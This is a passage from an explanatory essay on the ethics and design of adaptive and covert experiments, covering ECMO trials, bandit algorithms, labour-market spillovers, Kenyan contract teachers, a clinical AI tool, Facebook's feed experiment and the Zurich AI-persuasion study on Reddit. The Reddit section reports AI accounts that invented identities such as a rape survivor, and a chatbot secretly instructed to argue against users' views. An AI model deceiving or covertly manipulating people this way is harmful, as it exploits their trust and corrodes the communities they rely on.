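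Other critics thought the Boston trial should never have begun. Ware defended the decision to stop random assignment by calculating that, after 19 babies, there was an 89% probability that ECMO was better and a 1% probability that it was worse. Royall (1989), in *Comment*, applied the same method to the ten randomly assigned babies in Michigan and got 90% and 1%. By Ware's reasoning, then, even the first random assignment in Boston was hard to defend. However, the calculation assumes at the outset that every survival rate on conventional care is equally plausible, and a doctor whose hospital had just saved 15 out of 15 babies would not assume that.

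Royall's criticism about consent is harder to answer. In both American trials, doctors sought consent only after random assignment, and only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues argued that doctors need consent for a new treatment but not for the usual one, and that parents who had to choose might blame themselves if their baby died. Royall called it a grave error not to inform the parents of the Boston babies on conventional care. Uncertainty about ECMO was a reason to run a trial, but it did not justify keeping the trial from those parents.

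A British trial finally produced strong evidence. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) reported on 185 babies from 55 hospitals, with a wider range of lung problems. The doctors kept the odds of assignment fixed as results came in. Of the 93 babies randomly assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. That is one extra survivor for every three or four babies assigned to ECMO. Among the children old enough to be assessed at age one, one in each group had a severe disability. Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2001) followed the surviving children to age four and again found that a policy of using ECMO improved survival, with a favourable outcome.

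If the British babies on conventional care had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 more of them would have lived. The Michigan design put about four fewer babies on conventional care than an even split of ten would have, but it left many doctors unpersuaded. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, blame the poor quality of the two American trials for slowing the spread of ECMO. A trial that protects its own patients can therefore harm later ones if doctors don't believe the result. A better Michigan trial might not have made the British one unnecessary, though, since doctors also wanted to know about costs and long-term health.

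### Whether shifting the odds is kinder

The case for adaptive assignment is that fewer patients get the worse treatment. Varatharajah and Berry (2022), in *A Contextual-Bandit-Based Approach for Informed Decision-Making in Clinical Trials*, warn that under ordinary random assignment "some participants may suffer and even die" for lack of the right treatment. They simulated bandit algorithms on records from a large stroke trial and reported a gain of 64% over random assignment in the share of patients who got the most suitable treatment. The gain rose to 73% when the algorithm also accounted for whether a patient had an irregular heartbeat. These figures don't measure how many more patients would have lived.

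Early luck can undo this benefit. Bartlett and colleagues expected the odds to stay near 50–50 if the treatments were equally good, which is true on average but not in every trial. Suppose both treatments save every baby. Each draw then adds a ball of the kind just drawn, so whichever treatment comes up first becomes more likely to come up again. After ten babies, every possible split is equally likely, and the chance of nine to one or wider is 4 in 11. With coin tosses it would be about 2 in 100. Chen, Lee and colleagues write in *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms* (2022) that the extreme imbalance in the Michigan trial has made it a key example for opponents of adaptive designs.

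The odds also depended on when a baby was born. The first baby had a 50% chance of conventional care and the tenth had a 9% chance, because the doctors had learned from the earlier births. Every successful trial helps later patients at some risk to earlier ones, but in a conventional trial all the participants at least have the same odds of getting each treatment.

Uneven odds are especially hard to defend once one treatment is known to be better. MacKay and Cohn (2023), in *Public Policy Experiments Without Equipoise*, accept that scarcity can justify a lottery in a policy trial, but deny that making the lottery uneven further justifies withholding a superior treatment. Scarcity could not have justified the Michigan lottery, because the doctors enrolled a baby only when ECMO was available.

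Equipoise also fades as evidence builds up. By the tenth baby, the Michigan odds were ten to one in favour of ECMO, and it would have been hard to explain to the parents why their baby should face any chance of conventional care. Ware preferred to switch everyone at once, partly to avoid a long period of very unequal odds. But under his rule, the next baby could still face an even chance of either treatment after three deaths on conventional care and none on ECMO.

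### Limits on exploration

A trial can reduce the influence of early luck by starting with a warm-up period, in which a set number of patients have an equal chance of each treatment. Extra starting balls have much the same effect more gradually, as does a version of Thompson sampling common in medical trials. The patients in the warm-up gain nothing from adaptation, but the later odds depend on more than one or two outcomes.

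Some health apps set a minimum probability for every arm, which keeps the odds from becoming too extreme. With a minimum of 20%, the chance of conventional care in Michigan would have stopped falling at the fourth baby. Doctors would have kept learning about conventional care and could have corrected for misleading early results. But on average, one in five of the later babies would still have received a treatment that looked much worse. A minimum is therefore easier to defend when the possible harm is mild, and it makes a stopping rule more important.

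Many medical trials leave the decision to stop to an independent data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside experts who see the results for each arm during the trial. In the British trial, such a board saw that ECMO had a clear advantage and advised the steering committee to stop enrolling babies, which it did in November 1995. Ware and his colleagues had thought their trial too small to need a board. He later wrote that outsiders might have helped with its difficult decisions.

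A board can also consider harms that the assignment rule leaves out. The Michigan urn recorded only whether a baby's lungs recovered or the baby died. One baby who counted as a success had a brain haemorrhage during ECMO, was left with severe brain damage and died at 18 months. Two others died after the trial from complications of conditions they were born with. These deaths do not show that ECMO was the wrong choice.

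### Whose uncertainty counts

If equipoise means that the individual doctor is undecided, the Michigan trial should not have started, because its doctors already expected ECMO to work better. In *Equipoise*, the philosopher London (2020) follows Benjamin Freedman, who argued in 1987 that the uncertainty that matters is disagreement in the expert community. Suppose half the doctors in a country are sure that treatment A is better and half are sure that B is. Forbidding a trial because no doctor is undecided would protect nobody, since patients would still get whichever treatment their own doctor prefers, and the disagreement would continue.

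London applies this idea to trials with shifting odds by treating the odds as a model of a divided profession. Critics instead treat the algorithm like a single doctor who has come to believe in A but still gives some patients B. In London's model, odds of 70 to 30 represent a profession in which 70% of experts prefer A, 30% prefer B, and each patient sees a randomly chosen expert. As results arrive, some experts change their minds and the odds move. London considers it acceptable to give a patient B as long as a reasonable minority of fully informed experts would recommend it for that patient.

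So a community's uncertainty can justify assigning someone to the arm that the algorithm rates lower, but only if the uncertainty is real. The odds don't show that it is. In Michigan they were ten to one for the tenth baby because the urn had started with one ball of each kind. With three of each, the same results would have produced odds of four to one, but experts' opinions would have been the same. Better evidence that the tenth draw met London's test is that Ware and his colleagues remained unconvinced after seeing the full results.

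The requirement that experts be informed is also hard to meet during a trial, because doctors elsewhere usually haven't seen the results and may disagree only for that reason. That kind of disagreement can't justify another random assignment. A monitoring board can see the data and judge whether informed doctors would still be divided. Ware similarly suggests that a board can represent the wider scientific community when the trial's own investigators are no longer neutral.

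A company whose product never stops learning needs someone to make the same judgement. The Michigan draws ended after ten babies because the doctors had written a stopping rule in advance. If a product has a million users a day and its algorithm must always give a losing option to at least 5% of them, at least 50,000 people will get that option daily until somebody changes the setting. Some exploration may still be worthwhile as users change, but someone who doesn't stand to gain from the product should decide how many users may get an option that looks worse, how much harm is tolerable, and what result or date ends the exploration. Continuing after that point should require a new decision.

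## Spillovers in France and failure at scale in Kenya

In the newborn trials, giving one baby ECMO did no harm to another, but when an employment programme helps one person win a vacancy, somebody else may lose it. A trial that compares the two people counts the second person's loss as part of the programme's benefit. Economists in France designed a trial to measure this kind of spillover. Another team, in Kenya, tested whether a programme that worked for a charity would also work for a government. Both programmes were fixed and involved no AI, but the same problems can mislead a system that learns from how individual users fare.

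### Job counselling in France

In 2007 the French labour ministry began paying private agencies to find work for graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Each graduate who enrolled got a caseworker to meet every week. An agency could earn up to €2,100 per graduate, but it received most of that only if the graduate found a lasting job and kept it.

Earlier studies had mostly found that such counselling got people into work sooner. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, asked whether some of those people were taking jobs that others would have got. They randomised in two stages, after sorting 235 local labour markets, each the territory of one public employment office, into groups of five similar areas. First, they randomly assigned each area in a group a different share of graduates to help: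 none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all. Then they randomly selected that share of the area's eligible graduates, and the agencies invited those selected to enrol. The areas with no programme showed how graduates fared when nobody nearby had extra help.

The economists surveyed the graduates eight months later. Among those who had been out of work at the start, invited graduates were 2.5 percentage points more likely than uninvited ones in the same areas to have a stable job, meaning a permanent post or a contract of more than six months. But the uninvited graduates were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in areas with no programme. Compared with graduates in those areas, invited graduates were only about 0.4 points more likely to have one, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. An ordinary trial, without the areas that had no programme, would have found only the 2.5-point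 gain and made the programme look like a modest success. After a year, even that gain had disappeared, according to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials on poverty. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the programme created a negligible number of jobs for its cost.

The evidence of harm to the uninvited graduates is suggestive but not conclusive. The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only at a looser threshold than the customary one. The loss should also have grown with the share of graduates invited, but the economists could not detect that pattern and had little chance of doing so. Eligible graduates made up on average 19% of young people looking for work, so inviting 75% of them rather than 25% raised the share of a market's young job seekers who were invited by less than ten points. Only 35% of invited graduates then enrolled.

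Better evidence comes from where the losses occurred. Crépon and colleagues found them in depressed areas during the 2008 recession but no sign of them elsewhere, as one would expect if people were competing for a limited number of jobs. J-PAL puts the loss in the most competitive markets at 7.7 points. The losses also fell mainly on men, which the economists could not explain. They also lacked the data to measure losses among people ineligible for the programme, such as job seekers without a degree, who may have wanted the same jobs.

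Graduates could turn down the counselling, but nobody could opt out of competing for jobs with those who received it. Including areas with no programme could not prevent these losses either, but it let researchers detect them before the ministry took the agencies' apparent success at face value.

### A twenty-point gain and no new jobs

Suppose a town has 200 job seekers and 100 vacancies. Without a programme, 100 people find work, so each has a 50% chance. The town then picks half the job seekers at random and helps them apply sooner and interview better. Employers hire 60 of the 100 people with help and 40 of the 100 without it. The trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points, but the total number of people hired is still 100. The gap arises because the helped group gained ten jobs that the unhelped group would otherwise have had. If the town now helps everyone, 200 well-prepared people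 will compete for 100 vacancies, and each will again have a 50% chance.

The lottery is fair to these 200 people, since each also had an even chance of a job before the draw. But it could only hurt people outside the lottery who wanted the same vacancies.

Now suppose the help comes from an app that writes job applications, and a bandit algorithm earns a reward whenever a user gets a job. Version A succeeds with 60% of its users and version B with 40%, so the algorithm moves people to A. Suppose also that A's users are always one and a half times as likely to get a job as B's. When 160 people have A and 40 have B, about 86 of A's users (54%) and 14 of B's (36%) find work. Both rates have fallen because more people have the better applications. But A is still 18 points ahead, so the algorithm keeps moving people until all 200 have A, and the number with jobs is still 100.

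The algorithm has recorded every user's result correctly, but it wrongly treats the gap between A and B as what a user would gain from switching, when part of that gain comes at other users' expense. When outcomes are measured by regret, each switch from B to A seems to save about a fifth of a job.

A company that tracked the total number of successful users would see it stay at 100. That check works only because everyone in this town uses the app. If only half did, users could find more jobs at the expense of everyone else, and the company would see its total rise. To detect this, it would need to know how many people in the whole town had found work.

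Some of the gain may be real, because better applications might fill a vacancy that would otherwise have stayed open, or lead an employer to create a post. Many services involve no such contest. An assistant that explains fractions to one child takes nothing away from another. The risk is greatest where users compete for something scarce, such as jobs, flats or customers.

### Randomizing whole groups

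Airbnb measured this kind of error in its own business. For six days in March 2019, the company charged guests higher fees on some of 2.6 million listings and lower fees on others. No algorithm adjusted the fees as results came in. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test was run in two ways at once. Listings that people tended to view during the same search were grouped together, with at most 1,000 listings in a group. In a quarter of the groups, each listing was randomly assigned its own fee. In the rest, every listing in a group had the same fee.

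When Airbnb randomized fees by individual listing, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. When it randomized fees by groups of listings, the estimated reduction was 0.277. About 20% of the first estimate therefore came from spillover. Guests who saw a mixture of fees probably chose the cheaper places, which they could not do if Airbnb raised fees everywhere. The true error may have been larger, because guests could still compare listings from different groups.

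To limit spillover, experimenters can assign everyone in a group whose members compete with or influence one another, such as a town, a region or a school, to the same version. Spillover then stays mostly inside the group, where it is measured as part of the result. In a market, this also keeps a seller from being charged a higher fee than the rival next door. When a market has no natural boundaries, a company can instead alternate versions, giving everyone A in one period and B in the next. Holtz and colleagues point out that this works poorly for Airbnb, because guests often return over days or weeks before they book, so a fee they saw in one period can affect what they do in another.

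Group assignment also makes experiments less precise. If people in the same town tend to have similar results, a test on 100,000 people in 50 towns may have little more statistical power than a test on 50 people. A bandit algorithm that assigned whole towns would therefore learn more slowly than one that assigned individuals.

If a model that updates itself learns from users in Lyon and also serves users in Lille, Lille is no longer a clean comparison. Each group would need its own copy of the model. Alternating by week would not help, because the model would carry what it learned in the first week into the second.

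### Contract teachers in Kenya

Randomizing whole towns can show what happens when everyone in a town gets a programme, but not what happens when a different organisation takes it over. Kenya's government faced this problem when it decided to hire teachers on short contracts. Its primary schools were short of 61,000 teachers, and trials in several countries had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on such contracts. Contract teachers cost far less than civil servants, and in principle a school could replace those who taught badly.

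Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested the idea during the pilot phase of the government's programme (*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, 2018). They chose 24 schools in each of the country's eight provinces, 192 in all. Of these, 64 randomly chosen schools got a contract teacher through World Vision Kenya, part of an international charity, another 64 got one through the education ministry, and the remaining 64 got none. The ministry and the charity offered the same contracts, and the teachers started in June 2010.

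When the researchers tested pupils in October 2011, they found that the extra teacher had raised scores in the charity's schools by about 0.18 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the range to above roughly 57 in every 100 pupils. In the ministry's schools, the effect was indistinguishable from zero, though these schools had started with somewhat higher scores and the estimate depends on how the researchers adjust for this. Even so, the charity's result makes it hard to argue that contract teachers simply don't work in Kenya.

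Differences between the teachers explain little of the gap. Bold and colleagues put more weight on politics. In October 2010, four months into the pilot, political pressure led the ministry to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, and within a year the government had made them permanent. The threat of dismissal has little force when teachers expect their jobs to become permanent. The deal did not cover the teachers in the trial, but J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* reports that those among them whom the government had hired were less likely to believe that their jobs depended on performance.

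The ministry also ran its part of the programme less well. Its teachers were in class 63% of the time, compared with 73% for the charity's teachers. The ministry's teachers were paid about three months late rather than two, and fewer of their schools had a monitoring visit. Of these last two problems, only late pay had a clear statistical link with smaller gains. Random assignment establishes that it mattered who ran the programme, but Bold and colleagues call their findings about the reasons tentative.

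Government programmes sometimes do better than private ones. Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand (2013) studied another French trial, which tested counselling for people at risk of long-term unemployment. They found that the public version raised participants' chance of leaving unemployment for a job by 10.2 percentage points, while the private version raised it by 4.5.

The researchers caught the failure in Kenya because they had included ministry-run schools in the trial. If they had worked with the charity alone, they would have found a gain and recommended expansion. The pilot was meant to guide the national programme, but a pilot can protect the public only if the people who control the expansion agree to wait for the results. The ministry expanded before there were any, and it left out the features that had produced the largest gains.

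### Whether learning in place solves the problem

An online learning system seems well suited to avoiding scaling failure because it learns from the people who use it and the staff who run it, so nobody has to assume that a charity's results will hold for a ministry. The Kenyan trial gives this argument some support. Pupils in the charity's schools did best when local school committees hired the teachers, while pupils in the ministry's schools did best when officials hired them centrally. A government that copied the charity's best version would have chosen the wrong one for its own schools, but a system that learned separately from each organisation could have found the better arrangement for each.

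Those winning versions were probably not as good as they looked. The researchers varied teachers' pay, who hired the teachers, and whether school committees received training, which made eight combinations for each organisation. The ministry's best combination raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations, although its schools gained nothing on average. The charity's best raised them by 0.81. The first figure comes from four schools and the second from at most eight, and Bold and colleagues warn that such small groups support only limited comparisons.

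When many versions are tested, the one with the highest result probably owes some of that result to luck. Suppose eight versions all raise scores by exactly 0.1 standard deviations, and chance typically pushes each measured result up or down by 0.2. The best of the eight will, on average, appear to raise scores by almost 0.4. A second trial of that version would probably show a smaller effect, even if nothing had gone wrong when the programme expanded.

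A bandit algorithm partly corrects this error because it keeps sending people to the apparent winner and lowers its estimate as ordinary results come in. A company that launches one winner after another makes no such correction, so it will overstate how much the product has improved if it adds up the gains measured in each winning test. It can get a more accurate figure by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for some months after each launch.

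Conditions may also change faster than a system can learn. The French economists had to wait eight months to see whether a graduate had found a stable job. A system that began testing different kinds of counselling in the autumn of 2007 would have had its first results in the summer of 2008, just as the recession was making them obsolete. It could have used a quicker measure, such as the number of job interviews, but early results can mislead. Even the eight-month results were too favourable, because the gains were gone by the end of the year.

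Organisations also react to programmes. In July 2008 the French ministry offered the agencies a separate counselling contract that paid better. The agencies appear to have almost stopped working on the programme in the trial, and some graduates from the comparison group began getting help under the new contract. An algorithm with data only on who found work would have estimated that counselling had lost its effect. The economists knew about the new contract, saw that enrolment had collapsed, and left the affected graduates out of their analysis.

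Some reactions come only when a programme is large. Kenya's teachers' union organised against the hiring of 18,000 new teachers, but it might have ignored the 64 posts the ministry had in the trial. A system that tests a change on 1% of its users can't learn from opposition that starts only when the change is expanded. Small tests can also mislead for other reasons, as OpenAI's did before a ChatGPT update in 2025. Continuous learning would at least show that results had worsened after expansion, but by then the change would have reached everyone.

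### An AI safety net in Nairobi's clinics

A recent AI tool shows how much can depend on the organisation around a model. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes. A green mark means it found no problem, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red warning interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but need not follow it.

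*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers, about half of whom were randomly assigned the tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the notes without knowing who had used it. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. Patients whose clinical officers had the tool were not significantly more likely to say they felt better. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

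In the first month, officers who could see the tool's warnings left only slightly fewer serious problems uncorrected than officers who could not. Penda could make this comparison because the software also produced warnings for the second group but kept them hidden. Penda's staff read the warnings and found that most were sound. When they watched officers at work, they saw that many replies came too late to be useful, so engineers cut the average delay to less than three seconds. Penda also stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics could not perform. It then appointed an enthusiastic user in each clinic to coach colleagues, and told officers how they ranked at acting on warnings. The officers began to correct many more of the problems, and the tool's effect grew.

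Penda's staff rewrote AI Consult's code and instructions; the system did not update itself. The officers learned from its warnings, and the share of visits in which their first notes triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. This learning is a good reason to randomize officers rather than patients, since an officer who learns from a warning about one patient will treat the next one differently.

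In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. They kept the model and its instructions fixed and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients, to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

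The tool did improve officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. They rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Unlike Penda in the earlier study, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason patients did no better. Another is that Penda's ordinary care was already fairly good.

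An average can also hide an occasional large benefit. Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One case can't show how often this happens, and the trial was too small to reliably measure rare benefits or harms.

In the first study, Penda relied on its general consent form, and an ethics board agreed that this was enough because patients were getting the care they would have had anyway while the tool was introduced. In the second, research assistants asked every patient for written consent and explained that an AI tool might be helping the officer. An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

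If AI Consult had trained itself to give advice that officers accepted, it would have learned in the first month to give fewer sound warnings, because officers were ignoring them. Penda's staff read the warnings, saw that they were right, and worked on the delays and the coaching instead.

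## Covert experiments on Facebook and Reddit

The people in two well-known online experiments did not know they were taking part, unlike the patients in the second trial of AI Consult. In 2012 Facebook altered which of their friends' posts 689,003 users saw, to test whether this would change the mood of the users' own posts. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum under invented identities. Both experiments tested systems that did not update themselves from people's reactions.

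### A week of altered news feeds

Facebook's news feed shows each user a selection of friends' posts, because friends usually write more than anyone can read. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how Facebook changed the selection for one week in January 2012. Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. For one group of users, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time the feed loaded, depending on the user's ID number. A second group lost negative posts in the same way. Each group had a comparison group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

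People who saw fewer positive posts used about 10 fewer positive words and 4 more negative words per 10,000. Seeing fewer negative posts had about the same effect in the opposite direction. Such small differences were detectable only because each group had about 155,000 people. Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread through a social network without direct contact, but they counted words and didn't ask people how they felt. Their method would classify "I'm not happy" as a positive post because it contains "happy". The small average effect also can't show whether the week-long experiment was harder on people who were already depressed.

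The paper's case for consent was that the experiment complied with Facebook's data use policy, which every user accepts when opening an account. Software counted the words, so no researcher read anyone's posts. That addresses a privacy concern, but it doesn't show that people agreed to have their feeds altered. Kashmir Hill reported in Forbes in 2014 that Facebook had added the word "research" to the policy four months after the experiment. Adding it earlier would have made little difference, because no one could have learned from a general mention of research that Facebook might hide friends' good news for a week. The policy also didn't let users refuse the experiment and keep their accounts.

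Kramer worked at Facebook, while Hancock and Guillory were at Cornell University when they helped design the study. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After the paper caused an outcry, the journal published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which its editor, Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research. He was still concerned that Facebook's methods "were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

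### The A/B illusion

The bioethicist and legal scholar Michelle Meyer argued in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015) that the critics had overlooked Facebook's usual practice. The company was already choosing which posts people saw, and nobody knew how those choices affected them. Some researchers suspected that friends' cheerful posts made people feel worse about their own lives, while others thought that gloomy posts made people gloomier. If either group was right, the ordinary feed might be harming people every day, and an experiment was a good way to find out. Meyer calls the critics' mistake the "A/B illusion". People object when a company gives policy A to half its users and policy B to the rest, even though they would have accepted either policy if the company had imposed it on everyone without a test.

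In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) looked for this pattern using short written scenarios. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. Some participants read that the director printed the steps on every doctor's badge, some that he hung them on posters, and some that he ran a randomized trial of badges against posters. Across 16 studies with 5,873 people, participants often rated the trial as less appropriate than either policy alone. Well-educated people and professionals in the relevant fields did so as much as anyone else. Some participants seemed to think that a policy needs consent if it covers half of a population but not if it covers everyone. Others seemed to think that experts should already know what works, but neither belief fully explained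 the effect.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn disputed this interpretation. In the six studies of *Critical Condition* (2020), people rated a company's experiment no lower than the worst policy it contained. They also showed how averages can create an apparent dislike of experiments. Suppose one person gives policy A five points and policy B two, and another does the reverse, so each policy averages 3.5. If both people give the experiment two points because it includes the policy they dislike, it averages only two, even though neither person objects to random assignment.

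Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then had each participant rate both policies and the experiment. In five studies with 1,955 people, many approved of both policies but still disapproved of the experiment, so the averages can't fully explain the effect. But Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023) stated their conclusion in their title, *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. The effect seems to be real in some scenarios, but that isn't enough to show that it caused the anger at Facebook.

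The illusion also requires two policies that people would accept, and users probably would not have accepted a feed that hid up to 90% of their friends' cheerful posts. Even those who would have accepted it might have objected to the secrecy and the purpose. Users could reasonably expect Facebook to pick posts that would interest them, but not to make some feeds gloomier in order to study what they wrote. Fair randomization does not address that complaint. However, participants in *Critical Condition* accepted experiments that involved deception and no consent, provided they accepted each policy. But they had only read about the deception in a survey and had not been deceived themselves.

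Meyer makes a good case for testing the news feed, but a weaker one for doing so in secret. Even the largest effect in the study was so small that researchers need about 40,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. Facebook had hundreds of millions of users and could probably have found enough volunteers by asking. It could also have told everyone afterwards what it had done.

### AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

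On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a symbol called a delta. The forum bans undisclosed AI.

The Zurich researchers, who have remained anonymous, wanted to know how persuasive AI would be there. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the researchers' method. For each chosen post, the software generated 16 possible replies, a language model ranked them, and the top-ranked reply was posted after a random delay. Some replies responded only to the post. Others also used a model's guesses, based on the poster's history, about their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. A third kind came from a model that the researchers had trained beforehand on old comments that had won deltas. The method had no step for updating a model with the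 reactions to its comments, so the system did not learn continuously.

According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the 1,532 that were in a public archive. In 43% of comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a nationality, a job or a past trauma. In 65%, it appealed to personal experience, which the software did not have. Only 4% claimed formal qualifications. The accounts disagreed with the poster in 93% of comments, but in 73% they also conceded something. Earlier studies found that most human replies on the forum made no claim to authority of any kind, though those replies came from other threads.

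These categories are broad, so the 43% does not show how many comments invented something as serious as a trauma. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), by the forum's moderators, describes the worst cases: one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a counsellor for abuse victims, and a third a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the moderators that they had checked every comment for harm before it was posted, so by their account a person had read and approved the rape survivor's story.

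### The ethics committee and the complaint

A faculty ethics committee at the university had reviewed the project and, according to Ho (2025), advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers did neither. A university spokesperson, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, said the committee's assessments are recommendations and not legally binding. The moderators say the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

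The "disclosure step" in the approved plan did work. On 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers wrote to the moderators. Reddit had been removing some of the accounts for breaking its terms, and only 13 of the 34 were still active when the moderators published a list. But the moderators learned that the accounts were part of an experiment only because the researchers told them.

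The moderators complained to the university and asked for an apology, a review of how the committee had approved the study, and a commitment not to publish it. The committee replied that it had investigated and formally warned the lead researcher. It said that it had no power to stop publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment.

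The public reaction led Reddit to ban the remaining accounts and threaten legal action, and led the researchers to decide not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The private complaint had not achieved this. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Swissinfo reported that a data protection official was also concerned about the profiling of users.

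The withdrawn draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reported that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* points out that the study did not control for bots, trolls or deleted posts, so some of the users who awarded deltas may have been bots. A delta also records only a user's decision to award it at the time, and the researchers did not check whether the change of mind lasted.

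### Harm to a community

The university's committee called the risks minimal, which may be true for most people who received a reply, but the experiment could also harm the forum. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots and, if they didn't, whether the forum could serve its purpose. Someone who changes their mind after reading a survivor's story is relying on the survivor being real. Once readers know that some of these stories were fake, real survivors have a harder time being believed, even by people who never saw an AI comment. Consent from each person who received a reply would not have covered this spillover.

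The forum may already have been full of undisclosed bots, in which case its members' trust was misplaced and the experiment only exposed the problem. That would be useful to know, but the researchers could have exposed it without adding more than 1,700 fake comments, and the moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. Nobody appears to have measured whether people took part less or trusted each other less afterwards, so the size of the harm is unknown.

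In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst suggests that the researchers should have asked the moderators first. She compares the forum to a school, where a researcher needs the administration's permission before starting. She also thinks posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category. Moderators' permission is more convincing than the proxy consent that social networks have given on their users' behalf, because moderators are there to protect the forum and have no product to improve. It still wouldn't entitle researchers to deceive individual members about a rape. The moderators say they would have refused, so the researchers would have had to look for participants elsewhere.

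### Whether volunteers could have answered the question

The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum. That method deceives nobody, but it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind.

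In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited and paid 6,923 people to hold text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. In the main studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Because the researchers knew who their participants were, they could question many of them again five to ten months later. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

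All the participants gave informed consent, and two review bodies approved the research. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI, which was the one thing the Zurich team said it needed to conceal. This design answers most of the Zurich team's question, and does so better, because it includes a proper comparison group and measures opinions before and after.

But it does not show what happens when nobody is paying people to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary life by building a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.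 Even after the team added features that encouraged talk about economics, 40% of this group never saw basic income mentioned. The secret arguments shifted support for a monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. By contrast, one openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 points.

Velez and colleagues told participants at the start that they might see persuasive information, but not what it would be about or that the chatbot might have hidden instructions. This is a reasonable compromise, because people can consent to persuasion without knowing the topic. The researchers acknowledge that the warning may have made participants more sceptical, so the true effect of secret persuasion could be somewhat larger than the study measured. Researchers studying a forum could use a similar warning.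 They could invite people to a private copy of r/ChangeMyView and tell them that some of the other members might not be who they claimed to be.

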